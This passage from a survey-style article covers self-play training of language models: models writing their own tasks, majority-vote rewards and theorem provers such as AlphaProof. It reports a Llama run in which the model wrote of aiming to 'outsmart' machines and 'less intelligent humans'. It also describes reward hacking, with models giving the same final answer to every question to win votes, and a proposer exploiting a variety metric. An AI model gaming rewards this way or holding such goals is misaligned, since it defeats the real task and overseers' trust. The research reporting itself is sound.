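The only task that Zhao and colleagues supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have started without it. They trained several models, mainly versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, and tested them on three programming and six mathematics benchmarks. The comparison models had learned from human-made problems by reinforcement learning:

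| System | Starting model | Human-made problems | Programming | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| AceCoder-Rule | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |

Absolute Zero's best 7-billion-parameter model averaged 50.4, against 48.6 for the best model of that size trained on human problems, but the two started from different models. Human problems gave a slightly better result when training started from the general Qwen2.5-7B, while Absolute Zero was clearly ahead of AceCoder when both started from the version specialised in code. Small differences also mean little here, since solving one more AIME problem would raise a model's average by about 0.3 points. Overall, the tasks a 7-billion-parameter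 model wrote for itself seem to have been about as useful as tens of thousands of human problems.

The gain in mathematics is more surprising, because Absolute Zero's training tasks were all about programs. The Coder model's mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, while models trained on human programming problems gained less than one point on average. Some of this gain may be specific to Qwen models, since a related one improved greatly even with random rewards. Absolute Zero raised Llama-3.1-8B's overall average only from 16.0 to 19.2, while training on human mathematics problems raised it to 20.5.

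Training the proposer added only 1.4 points to the final average when Zhao and colleagues tested its effect on the general Qwen model. The model started at 39.8 and reached 46.8 with the full method, compared with 45.4 when they only prompted the current model to write tasks, without training it for that role. Using only deduction tasks lowered the final average to 43.3, and not showing the proposer any past tasks lowered it to 43.8. The variety of the tasks seems to have contributed more than training the proposer to gauge their difficulty.

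### What "zero data" means

The model had already been trained on an enormous amount of human text and code, which is the obvious objection to the phrase "zero data". The best result came from the version with extra training on code, and larger models gained more, with 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion. People also chose the three task types, wrote the instructions and supplied the interpreter.

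Zhao and colleagues are open about this. They use "zero" as DeepSeek did, to mean reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretrained model. They add "absolute" because no problems or answers come from outside during that training. The name is accurate under this definition, but the claim is much weaker than the one for AlphaZero, whose network began with random weights.

Zhao and colleagues also report a safety concern. During one of the Llama runs, the model wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". One passage from a small model is poor evidence of a lasting goal, but people do have less control over what a model practises when it writes its own training tasks. They conclude that the method still needs human oversight.

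### Opponents, documents and whole environments

Later systems changed where the problems come from. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes SPIRAL and SPICE as the earlier systems closest to its own. SPIRAL brings back the opponent by having copies of a language model play zero-sum text games, where the rules determine the winner. SPICE keeps the proposer but bases its questions on documents, which can give it new material. A proposer that relies on its own knowledge can ask only about what the model already knows.

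In SPADE, the model writes complete interactive environments as programs, such as a word-guessing game or a set of simulated office tools. It then tries to succeed in them over many steps. The model also writes a hint for each environment. The designer's reward depends partly on

(average score with the hint) − (average score without it)

If the solver wins 90% of games with the hint and 20% without it, the difference is 0.7. The difference is zero for a trivial environment, where the solver doesn't need the hint, and for an impossible one, where the hint doesn't help. Unlike Absolute Zero's formula, this measure can distinguish a very hard task from an impossible one even if the solver fails every unaided attempt. But a solver that always fails without the hint has no successes to learn from. SPADE therefore gives more weight to a second term, which favours environments where the solver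 wins 40–60% of the time.

SPADE raised a 30-billion-parameter model's average on eight benchmarks from 50.2 to 58.3. Training on human-built environments instead raised it to 53.0. Most of SPADE's gain was on reasoning puzzles, and the score on the 2025 AIME barely changed (61.5 to 62.8).

These results depended on human writing, because the designer drew on 15,000 documents about mathematics and science. Without them, the average reached only 53.5, and at one point the designer produced the same maze task 41 times in a row. In another test, the designer kept the documents but was not trained and had no memory of past environments. The solver's average then fell to 40.5, below its score before training, so practising on self-made tasks can make a model worse.

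### Using the most common answer as the reward

Absolute Zero and SPADE judge the model's output by running code, and SPIRAL uses the rules of a game. Most questions can't be checked in either way. The simplest substitute is *majority voting*. The model answers a question several times, the most common answer is treated as correct, and each attempt that matches it receives a reward of 1.

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) applies this to the test problems themselves, which people supply without the answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports the results of training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with TTRL on a 500-problem version of MATH. When the model answered each problem 64 times, its most common answer was right for 66.4% of the problems before training and 85.2% afterwards.

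Other systems have the model write the questions too. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of a model and trains one to propose questions and the other to solve them, using the solver's majority answers as labels. After three rounds, the average score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on general reasoning tests rose by 3.8 points. Self-Questioning Language Models and Language Self-Play instead use one model for both roles, as Absolute Zero does.

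### When voting rewards the wrong answer

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at each of two problems, and GRPO calculates the advantages as before:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts with the right answer | 4 | 3 |
| Attempts with wrong answer X | 2 | 4 |
| Attempts with wrong answer Y | 2 | 1 |
| Advantage of a right attempt, using the true answer | +1.00 | +1.29 |
| Advantage of a right attempt, using the vote | +1.00 | −1.00 |

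On the first problem, training on the vote works as well as training with a checker, but on the second it makes the right answer less likely and wrong answer X more likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single problem, continued training on the vote drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right.

If 60% of the problems in a set resemble the first and 40% resemble the second, the model starts with an average accuracy of 45%. Training raises accuracy to 100% on the first group and lowers it to zero on the second, so the average becomes 60%. Voting gave the same accuracy before any training, so this is another case of sharpening.

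After TTRL training, the model's average accuracy on a single attempt was higher than the original accuracy of the vote. Wilson and colleagues attribute this to all problems sharing the same network. Each training step combines adjustments from many problems, and a problem's own adjustment accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. Adjustments from wrong votes on different problems tend to push the network in unrelated directions and largely cancel out, while correct adjustments have more in common and add up.

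They tested this on five models from the Qwen and Llama families by calculating the update from votes and the update from true answers on the same attempts. Once they corrected for sampling noise, the two pointed in the same direction. They also tried corrupting the true labels. If each label is flipped at random with probability ε, the expected update is

(1 − 2ε) × (the update with true labels)

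Flipping 30% of the labels at random therefore shrinks the update to 40% of its size but doesn't change its direction. Whether the errors share a pattern matters most. When the flips followed a rule based on the length of the answer, flipping 20% of the labels produced an update that had little in common with the correct one, and flipping 31% produced one that pointed slightly in the opposite direction.

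In a short training run on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, training on majority-vote labels corrected some answers to problems outside the training set. Before training, the model's most common answer was wrong for 66 of the 134 hardest problems in the MATH test. After 20 steps, it was right for 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation would explain. Over the whole 500-problem test, the accuracy of the most common answer rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote labels and to 84.5% with true labels.

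### Confident agreement on wrong answers

In longer runs, the model can learn an error that is rewarded on every problem. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems, taking a vote among 32 attempts at each problem. On test problems from other competitions, the model at its best was about twice as accurate as before training. When trained on two of the three sets, it matched the peak accuracy of a model trained with true answers.

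But when the model trained on the third set, of 17,398 harder problems, test accuracy rose for 400–600 steps and then collapsed, while training with true answers continued to improve it. The voting reward jumped as accuracy collapsed, because the attempts now agreed almost perfectly. The model was writing what looked like random text, followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. Accuracy also collapsed when the researchers trained the model on one of the easier sets for more than two passes.

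The optimisation had worked correctly, because a model that gives the same answer to everything wins every vote and so earns the highest possible reward. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a smaller Qwen model trained on science questions. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly worked out that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. It did the same with a question about a spinning wheel. Every attempt ended in 0, so each received full reward, and shared errors of this kind don't cancel out across problems.

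The early gains don't show that the model learned much from the votes, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improves with random rewards. Wilson and colleagues' measurements are better evidence that votes carry information, because they included two Llama models.

Shafayat and colleagues tried several ways of preventing the collapse:

- Stopping early worked well. Accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test, so a small set of problems with known answers was enough to choose the moment. This brings back some human labels.
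- Taking the votes once, from the original model, kept training stable and gave similar accuracy. But Wilson and colleagues found that fixed votes of this kind delivered much less of the correct update than fresh ones.
- Training only on the easiest third of the problems prevented collapse during three passes through them. The researchers could select these problems without labels, by choosing those where the model agreed with itself most often.

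*Co-rewarding* (2025) adds rephrased versions of each question. In tests on three Qwen models, the accuracy of its vote held steady, while that of ordinary majority voting fell sharply. Rephrasing alone can't rule out collapse, since a model that answers 0 to every question will also answer 0 to every rephrasing.

### Fewer new problems in longer runs

A second problem arises when the model also writes the questions, because the proposer then needs an estimate of how hard each one is. Without a checker, it can only measure how often the solver's answers agree. If half of them agree, the question may be usefully difficult, or it may be ambiguous or have no answer. A proposer that favors such questions therefore also favors those where a vote among the answers is least reliable.

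Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, show that self-labelling can quickly stop helping. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 45.3 to 50.6 on mathematics tests over three rounds of training on its own labels, and a smaller model improved from 37.1 to 40.3. Further rounds barely improved the models or made them worse, probably because errors in the labels accumulated.

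They also scored the variety of questions that models write without examples, by estimating how many distinct kinds of question a set contains. A thousand questions from DeepSeek-V4, a much stronger model, scored 12.0, while only 175 instructions written by people scored 20.0. When they used the whole human set to guide the proposer, the score rose to 29.1. Better models may therefore still need outside material to avoid repeating themselves.

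A proposer with a checker can also run out of variety. Liu and colleagues cite work by Ivison (2026) in which a proposer ended up writing a handful of nearly identical programs. Rewarding variety directly helped only for a while, because the proposer learned to exploit the measure of variety. Giving the proposer outside documents helped the longest.

### Practising for one hard problem

*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) uses the two roles to prepare for a single programming problem that has no checker. The proposer reads this target problem and writes simpler, related problems, each with a program that solves it. Running that program gives the correct outputs. The solver trains on these practice problems before attempting the target. The subtitle, *Scaling without a Verifier*, refers only to the target, because the practice problems have a checker.

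The pipeline writes the program first and the final problem statement afterwards, so that the statement describes what the program really does. The proposer's reward is

1 − 2|s − ½|

where s is again the solver's success rate. This is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. A success rate of one in eight earns only 0.25, compared with 0.875 under Absolute Zero's formula. Each training step mixes 16 new problems with 32 earlier ones that the solver gets right between 10% and 80% of the time.

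In one example, the target problem gives a list of numbers and a group size K. For each number, the solver has to find the largest possible greatest common divisor of a group of K numbers from the list that includes it. The first practice problem is to find the largest number that divides at least K members of the list. The next is to count how many members each divisor divides. The last is to find the largest divisor of each number that divides at least K members. This last problem is equivalent to the target but makes the key idea explicit. The proposer had simplified the target into a problem that the solver could practise with a checker.

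The test used 28 recent problems that Qwen3-8B sometimes solved, on average in about 27% of attempts. Self-play raised accuracy by 35 percentage points without a checker for the target problems. Voting did slightly better than self-play when the right solution was already the most common one, which was true of only 10 problems. Self-play did better when the right solution was the second most common. It also sometimes succeeded when the right solution ranked third or lower, where voting couldn't find it.

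However, self-play brought almost no gain on the nine problems that the original model solved in at most 10% of attempts. The proposer couldn't devise practice problems that led the model to solutions it almost never found. Yoshiyama and colleagues expect that problems this hard will require either outside information or a much stronger search.

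## How was AlphaZero's method carried over to formal proof?

In formal mathematics, a language model that practises on its own problems can check its answers reliably, which it can't do for most questions. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a proof, so it determines exactly whether the proof is correct, as the rules of Go determined who won AlphaZero's games. Lean also works as an exact simulator, since it computes what remains to be proved after each step. But unlike Go, mathematics has no short list of legal moves and no opponent of equal strength.

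### Two difficulties from 2022

OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) described two obstacles to applying AlphaZero's method to formal proof. First, a prover has infinitely many possible steps to choose from, because a step can include an expression that the prover has to generate. For instance, to prove that a number with some property exists, it may have to supply one. Second, a prover works on a set of statements instead of playing an opponent, and if a statement is too hard, there is no obvious way to produce easier ones that lead up to it.

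OpenAI handled the unlimited choice of proof steps by having a language model write them. Its researchers reasoned that self-play in games mainly provides exercises of suitable difficulty, so they replaced the missing opponent with statements of varying difficulty, collected by hand and without proofs. The prover searched for proofs, trained on those it found and then tried again. After eight rounds it solved 41.2% of miniF2F, a benchmark of formal competition problems, compared with 29.3% for the previous best system.

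That score is now far out of date. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) cites 99.6% for Seed-Prover, a system from the Chinese company ByteDance. But later provers kept both of OpenAI's solutions.

### A proof as a game for one player

DeepMind announced AlphaProof in July 2024, and *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. AlphaProof treats proving a theorem as a one-player game. The position is the list of goals still to prove. A move is a *tactic*, a Lean command that might apply a known theorem, split a goal into cases or simplify an expression. Lean carries out the tactic and returns the new goals, or an error if the tactic fails. The player wins when no goals remain.

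Take the theorem that 0 + n = n for every natural number n. Lean defines addition by two rules:

- a + 0 = a
- a + (b + 1) = (a + b) + 1

These rules give n + 0 = n immediately, but proving 0 + n = n requires induction. The prover has to show that this equation holds for n = 0, and that if it holds for some number k, it also holds for k + 1.

| Goal | Tactic | What Lean returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 + n = n | Induction on n | Two goals: 0 + 0 = 0, and 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1 given that 0 + k = k |
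| 0 + 0 = 0 | Apply the definition of addition | Nothing left to prove |
| 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1 | Rewrite the left side using the definition | (0 + k) + 1 = k + 1 |
| (0 + k) + 1 = k + 1 | Replace 0 + k with k | Nothing left to prove |

The prover receives Lean's response after each tactic. Kripner and Straka point out that a model that writes a whole proof at once must infer what each step does.

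### Searching when every goal needs a proof

AlphaProof adapts AlphaZero's tree search. Its policy suggests tactics, and its value function estimates how much work a goal still needs. Only one of the suggested tactics has to lead to a proof, but when a tactic splits a goal in two, the prover has to prove both parts.

Kripner and Straka built an open prover that closely follows AlphaProof's search. They set the reward for a finished proof at −d, where d is the number of tactics on the longest branch. In the example, 0 + 0 = 0 takes one tactic and the other goal takes two, so their values are −1 and −2. The induction step passes back the value of the harder goal minus 1 for its own tactic, which gives −3, although the proof has four tactics in all. *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on a post by AlphaProof's co-author Julian Schrittwieser, describes the same rule of passing back the value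 of the hardest part.

An earlier prover, HyperTree Proof Search, multiplied the estimated chances of proving separate goals, according to *Nazrin* (2026). If a tactic produced ten goals, each with a 90% chance of success, their combined value would be 35%. Under AlphaProof's rule, ten equally hard goals have the same value as one. This encourages the prover to break a theorem into short, independent parts.

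AlphaProof also needed changes to cope with an unlimited choice of moves. Its network generates six tactics at a time for a position, and the search can generate more at positions it keeps returning to. AlphaProof runs a single search for the whole theorem, because a prover can abandon any step that leads nowhere. AlphaZero runs a new search before every move because it has to commit to one.

DeepSeek had failed to get steady improvement from tree search over ordinary written reasoning, where steps were hard to define and partial solutions hard to judge. Lean removes much of that difficulty because each tactic is a definite step, Lean rejects invalid tactics immediately, and the remaining goals contain everything that matters for the rest of the proof.

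### From a million problems to 80 million statements

AlphaZero could start from random play, but random text is almost never a valid tactic, so AlphaProof's 3-billion-parameter network first trained on 300 billion tokens of text. This text was mathematics and code, according to *AlphaProof Paper*. The network then trained on 300,000 pairs of a position and a tactic, taken from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library.

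It also needed statements to prove, and people had written relatively few in Lean. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains that the team trained a version of Gemini, Google's general language model, to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. This translation, known as *autoformalisation*, produced about 80 million formal statements, or roughly 80 per problem.

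Many translations were imperfect, but Hubert says in *DeepMind's latest*, an article based on an interview with him, that approximate translations are useful too. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that n² > n for every whole number n above 1, and the translation leaves out "above 1". The translated statement is false, since 1² is not greater than 1. AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as often as it tries to prove them, so it can find this counterexample and learn from it. A faulty translation matters much more when someone wants the answer to a particular problem.

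The main training loop works like this:

1. A program called the matchmaker picks a statement.
2. AlphaProof searches for a proof or a disproof. The first search has 250 simulations, and each failure raises the number by 17%, up to a limit of 16,000, which it reaches after 27 failures.
3. If the search succeeds, the positions and tactics from the proof go into a store of up to 60 million pairs.
4. The network trains on the stored pairs, mixed with human examples from Mathlib, which make up 10% of the data.

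AlphaZero's policy learned from the share of search visits each move received, including moves it didn't play, whereas AlphaProof's policy learns to produce the tactics that appeared in successful proofs.

The matchmaker makes up for the lack of an opponent. After eight attempts at a statement, it sets a weight for how often the statement comes up again. The weight is 1 if AlphaProof sometimes proves the statement, 0.1 if it has never settled it, 0.001 if it proves it reliably, and 0 if it has disproved it. Practice therefore concentrates on statements at the edge of the prover's ability. The set of statements is fixed, whereas later provers such as STP and SGS train a model to write new ones.

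Lean checks proofs exactly, but Kripner and Straka found that one tool for running it accepted some invalid proofs. They therefore exported every finished proof to a separate file and checked it again.

### Training on one hard problem

If ordinary search fails, AlphaProof can keep learning while it works on a problem, a method known as *test-time reinforcement learning*. It generates variants of the problem (thousands, according to *AlphaProof Paper*) and runs the training loop on them until it can prove the original. For an inequality about four numbers, a helpful variant might be the same inequality for two. Proving the variants changes the network, which may then produce better tactics for the original.

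This gives the prover the easier statements that OpenAI's researchers had no obvious way to produce. The majority-vote method discussed earlier has the same name, but here Lean determines the reward, so agreement on a wrong answer is not rewarded. The idea was unusual at the time. Rute (2024), in a Lean forum discussion, knew of only one earlier paper, on TacticZero, that used reinforcement learning to prove a single theorem.

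Hubert and colleagues report how often AlphaProof solved past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which is for school students, and the Putnam competition, which is for North American undergraduates. One TPU-day is one day of computing on one of Google's AI chips.

| Method and computation per problem | IMO algebra | IMO number theory | IMO combinatorics | Putnam algebra | Putnam number theory |
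|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% | 26.9% | 27.2% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% | 41.2% | 39.5% |
| Test-time training, 50 TPU-days | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% | 48.7% | 57.6% |
| Test-time training, 500 TPU-days | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% | 61.5% | 66.7% |

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of test-time training, because the runs that used it also used at least 100 times as much computation as the longer searches. Moving to test-time training brought a larger gain than the earlier 360-fold increase in search in IMO algebra, but a smaller one in IMO number theory. In one subject, Putnam geometry, the solve rate fell from 39.5% with 12 TPU-hours of search to 35.0% with 500 TPU-days of test-time training.

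Combinatorics improved least. Even with 500 TPU-days per problem, AlphaProof solved only about a fifth of the IMO's combinatorics problems.

### The 2024 Olympiad

DeepMind entered AlphaProof in the 2024 IMO alongside AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem of the competition, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

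The systems' four complete solutions earned 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score. This was one point short of gold, which 58 of the 609 contestants won. The comparison is loose because contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours, while the systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others.

People translated the contest problems into formal language by hand. The result also depended on a general language model, because all three of AlphaProof's problems asked for an answer, such as every pair of numbers that satisfies some condition, as well as a proof. According to a passage from the paper quoted in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, a forum thread that Wieser (2025) started, Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied hundreds of candidate answers, with the help of a programming tool and some hand-written examples. AlphaProof then had to prove or disprove the candidates.

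### What people supplied

| Human input | AlphaProof |
|---|---|
| Examples to imitate | 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, used before and during reinforcement learning |
| Ratings or answer labels | None for the prover, since Lean checked the proofs |
| Problems | About a million in ordinary language, and contest problems that people translated by hand |
| Rules or checker | Lean, and Mathlib's definitions, theorems and automated tactics |
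| Pretraining text | 300 billion tokens for the prover, and the text behind Gemini |
| Design and tuning | The search, the matchmaker's weights, and 100 past IMO and Putnam problems for testing the translator |

Besides examples, Mathlib supplies theorems and automated procedures that AlphaProof can use in its proofs. Hubert and colleagues reproduce AlphaProof's proof of an inequality from the 2020 IMO. The first of its two main tactics applies a theorem from Mathlib, the weighted inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. The second calls an automated procedure for inequalities and gives it a few expressions as hints. AlphaProof found the combination, but people had already proved the theorem and written the procedure, and the rules of chess provide no comparable results to build on.

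### AlphaGeometry's generated theorems

The original AlphaGeometry needed much less human material. It trained on more than 100 million artificial geometry problems and solved 25 out of 30 from the IMO (Chen and Jiang, 2026, *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*). A program generated the training problems by starting from random diagrams and using a deduction engine to work out what followed. Each conclusion came with its proof, so AlphaGeometry needed no human problems or solutions to train on.

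Some of these proofs relied on a point that the conclusion didn't mention. The generator removed such points from the problem statement, and the language model learned to put them back. The deduction engine can't add them itself, because it only reasons about points already in the diagram. When AlphaGeometry tries to solve a problem, the engine first deduces everything it can. If that isn't enough, the model suggests an extra point and the engine tries again.

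AlphaGeometry 2 used a Gemini-based model, trained from scratch on about ten times as much artificial data as the original system, and an engine about 100 times as fast. It could solve 83% of IMO geometry problems from the previous 25 years, compared with 53% for the original. At the 2024 IMO, it added a point that made a right angle with two of the given points and finished the proof within 19 seconds of receiving the formal problem.

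AlphaGeometry is closer to AlphaZero than AlphaProof is, in that it learned without human examples. But people wrote its deduction rules and chose the kinds of diagram it could draw, and the method relies on a narrow subject in which an engine can deduce many interesting facts on its own. AlphaProof used far more human input to cover much more of mathematics.

### Did tree search survive?

ByteDance's next prover dropped AlphaProof's search over single tactics. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with three models. One writes a proof in ordinary language, and another turns it into a Lean outline made up of smaller statements, or lemmas. The third tries to prove or disprove each lemma, and can run Lean, search Mathlib and write Python programs. If it can do neither, the system breaks the lemma down further, and if it disproves the lemma, the system revises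 the outline.

The team trained the third model by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a complete proof that Lean accepted and −1 for anything else. Its success rate on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, while the average number of tool calls per attempt fell from about 15 to 10. Like AlphaProof's matchmaker, the team avoided problems that were too easy or too hard, removing those the model proved more than three times in preliminary tests and those it never proved.

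Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 87.9% of PutnamBench, a set of 660 Putnam problems, compared with AlphaProof's 56.1%. For each problem, it used one Nvidia H20 chip for 10 days, while AlphaProof used 500 TPU-days. The chips differ, but not nearly enough to explain this 50-fold gap. Seed-Prover still explores a tree, but the tree is made of lemmas, and within each lemma the model's own reasoning replaces most of the search.

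General models have since gone further. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition, and *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two other systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, solved all 12. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes Numina-Lean-Agent as Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent, with added tools for Lean. Strong results in Lean evidently no longer require a model built only for proving theorems.

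*Aristotle* (2025) describes a prover that still uses Monte Carlo tree search and a learned value function, combined with reasoning in ordinary language. The prover reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 IMO problems.

DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, a successor that uses general language models, provides a more direct test of how much elaborate search adds. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system's best agent solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A basic agent that only wrote Lean code, read the checker's response and tried again solved the same nine, but it cost more on the hardest ones.

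Autoformalisation has also improved since AlphaProof, whose translator handled only the statements of problems. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that worked from two research papers and produced complete Lean proofs of their seven main theorems, about 27,000 lines in all. The system still received the exact statements to prove in a separate file.

These comparisons don't settle whether a small model with a good search could match a large general model given the same total computation. Kripner and Straka's prover solved 50.8% of miniF2F within 16 attempts per problem, using less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computation. That score is well below those of the best general systems, but the computation figures for provers built on existing language models usually leave out pretraining. The figures also don't reflect that general models have learned from far more human writing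 than AlphaProof's network or Kripner and Straka's.

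## Do provers that set their own problems keep improving?

AlphaProof practised on a fixed set of statements. A prover that also writes its own, with Lean checking the proofs, could keep improving as long as it learned something from the new statements.

### When every attempt fails

Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to learn from, and these can be extremely rare on hard problems. *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) gives an example from a run that used Isabelle, another proof assistant. At one point, the prover had made 32 attempts at each of 79,000 unproved statements, about 2.5 million in total, and only 131 attempts were correct. Training on so few proofs had almost no effect.

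In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied the extreme case, in which a model never succeeds. They gave the model a list of the connections in a star-shaped network with ten arms, each ten points long, and it had to write out the path from the centre to the end of one arm. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters failed every time.

Ordinary reinforcement learning had nothing to learn from, and three methods designed for rare successes failed too. Two reward reasoning steps that raise the chance of success, but no step does so if every continuation fails. The third encourages varied attempts in the hope that one will be right.

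When half of the training puzzles were easier ones with five arms of five points, the model learned to solve both these and the large ones using ordinary reinforcement learning. Other easy puzzles didn't help. With two arms of five points, the model learned to explore two arms and then answer. With five arms of two points, it learned to look up the answer in the list. In both cases it mastered the easy puzzles but made no progress on the hard ones.

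This was one small model on an artificial task, but a proposer in mathematics faces the same difficulty. An easier problem helps only if solving it practises something the hard problem requires, and the solver's success rate doesn't measure that.

### Conjectures from proved theorems

Dong and Ma's Self-play Theorem Prover, or STP, uses one language model as both proposer and solver. It works from LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 autoformalised statements. The proposer receives a statement the solver has already proved, the proof, and a lemma used in that proof, and writes a related conjecture.

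In one case the solver had proved that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1. The proposer turned this into 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ for every positive whole number n. The new statement is harder, but a similar expansion proves it.

In each round, the solver makes 32 attempts at every conjecture and every unproved statement from LeanWorkbook. STP then chooses which conjectures to train the proposer on:

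1. It keeps those that the solver proved at least once but in no more than a quarter of its attempts, with a proof that uses the given lemma.
2. It drops the 20% with the shortest proofs relative to the length of the statement. A long statement with a short proof is often complicated only on the surface.
3. It gives more weight to conjectures that resemble the unproved statements in LeanWorkbook.

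Dong and Ma added the weighting because most conjectures in early runs ended up being about algebraic manipulation, even when the original theorems included number theory.

Over 48 rounds in Lean, STP generated 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs. It proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook. The previous best system, which trained only on proofs of existing statements, had proved 13.2%. The conjectures gave the solver far more to learn from, and in the Isabelle run it proved at least 47% of them.

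The score of 28.5% is better than it looks, because many LeanWorkbook statements are false. Dong and Ma checked 20 of the unproved ones by hand and found that 13 were unprovable, often because a condition was missing. They estimate that a perfect prover would score somewhere between 38.7% and 68.5%.

### A solver, a proposer and a guide

STP builds on what the solver can already prove, while *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) starts from problems the solver can't solve. The paper's method, self-guided self-play (SGS), uses three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that had already had extensive reinforcement learning in Lean. One copy is the solver, one is the proposer, and the third is a *guide* that judges the proposer's problems.

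The task was to solve as many as possible of 3,323 target problems, which range from school to undergraduate level. Each round goes like this:

1. The proposer reads each target that the solver has never solved, and writes one simpler statement that might help with it.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new statement, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The guide scores each new statement against its target.
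4. The solver trains on its correct proofs, except those of problems it solved in more than half of its attempts. The proposer trains on its rewards, and the guide stays the same.

The proposer's reward for a statement is

R = R_solve × R_guide

As in Absolute Zero, R_solve is 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate, except that R_solve is 0 if s = 0. Here R_solve is also 0 if s is among the highest 30% in that round.

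The guide's score is

R_guide = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

with a minimum of 0. Relevance to the target runs from 0 to 5, and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the statement includes unnecessary assumptions and 0 if it doesn't. If complexity is 3 or 4, the whole score is 0.

As an invented example, suppose the target is to prove that a³ + b³ + c³ ≥ 3abc for positive numbers, and the proposer suggests a² + b² + c² ≥ ab + bc + ca. This is useful because the difference between the two sides of the target is (a + b + c) times the difference between the two sides of the suggestion. If the solver proves the suggestion in two of eight attempts, R_solve is 0.75. The guide might give it 5 for relevance and 0 for both complexity and redundancy, so R_guide is 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 and the reward is 6. SGS then rescales the round's rewards to run from 0 to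 1.

Suppose the proposer had attached three unrelated alternatives to the conclusion with "or". The solver might still succeed in two of eight attempts, but the guide would rate the complexity at 4, and the reward would be 0.

### A longer run and a higher ceiling

Bailey and colleagues trained for more than 230 rounds, much longer than earlier work of this kind. They counted a target as solved once any attempt succeeded. For comparison, they tuned three ordinary reinforcement learning methods and used the best one, which trained the solver in the same way but had no proposer.

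To estimate where each method would level off, they fitted the S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues used for RLVR, measuring computation by the number of attempts. SGS had a fitted ceiling of 67.1%, 7% higher than reinforcement learning alone. It passed that lower ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds.

SGS also solved almost 10% of the 1,346 target problems that reinforcement learning alone had failed to solve. The comparison favours SGS, because it includes only problems that reinforcement learning failed on, and a longer or repeated run might have solved some of them. SGS also had 8 million attempts, compared with 4 million for reinforcement learning. But SGS made steady progress on these problems from the start, so the extra attempts can't be the whole explanation.

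After 6.3 million attempts, the 7-billion-parameter solver had solved more targets than the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did with four attempts at each. By then the small model had made well over a thousand attempts at each target and had trained on its successes. This is good evidence that long training can make up for a nearly hundredfold difference in size on a chosen set of problems, but it doesn't show that the small model would do better on problems it had never seen.

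The fitted curve still flattens, and a ceiling of 67.1% would leave about 1,090 targets unsolved however long the run continued. The estimated ceiling fell by only 1.6% when the researchers left out the last 30% of the data. But as with the RLVR curves, a close fit can't prove that a ceiling exists.

Some of the remaining targets may also be impossible. The researchers removed statements that another prover could disprove and those that GPT-5 mini, a general model from OpenAI, judged unsolvable, but kept those for which its judgment was uncertain. Part of the apparent ceiling could therefore come from false statements, as in LeanWorkbook. The experiment is still evidence that self-play can improve a prover for longer and take it further, but it doesn't show that the improvement continues indefinitely.

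### Taking the system apart

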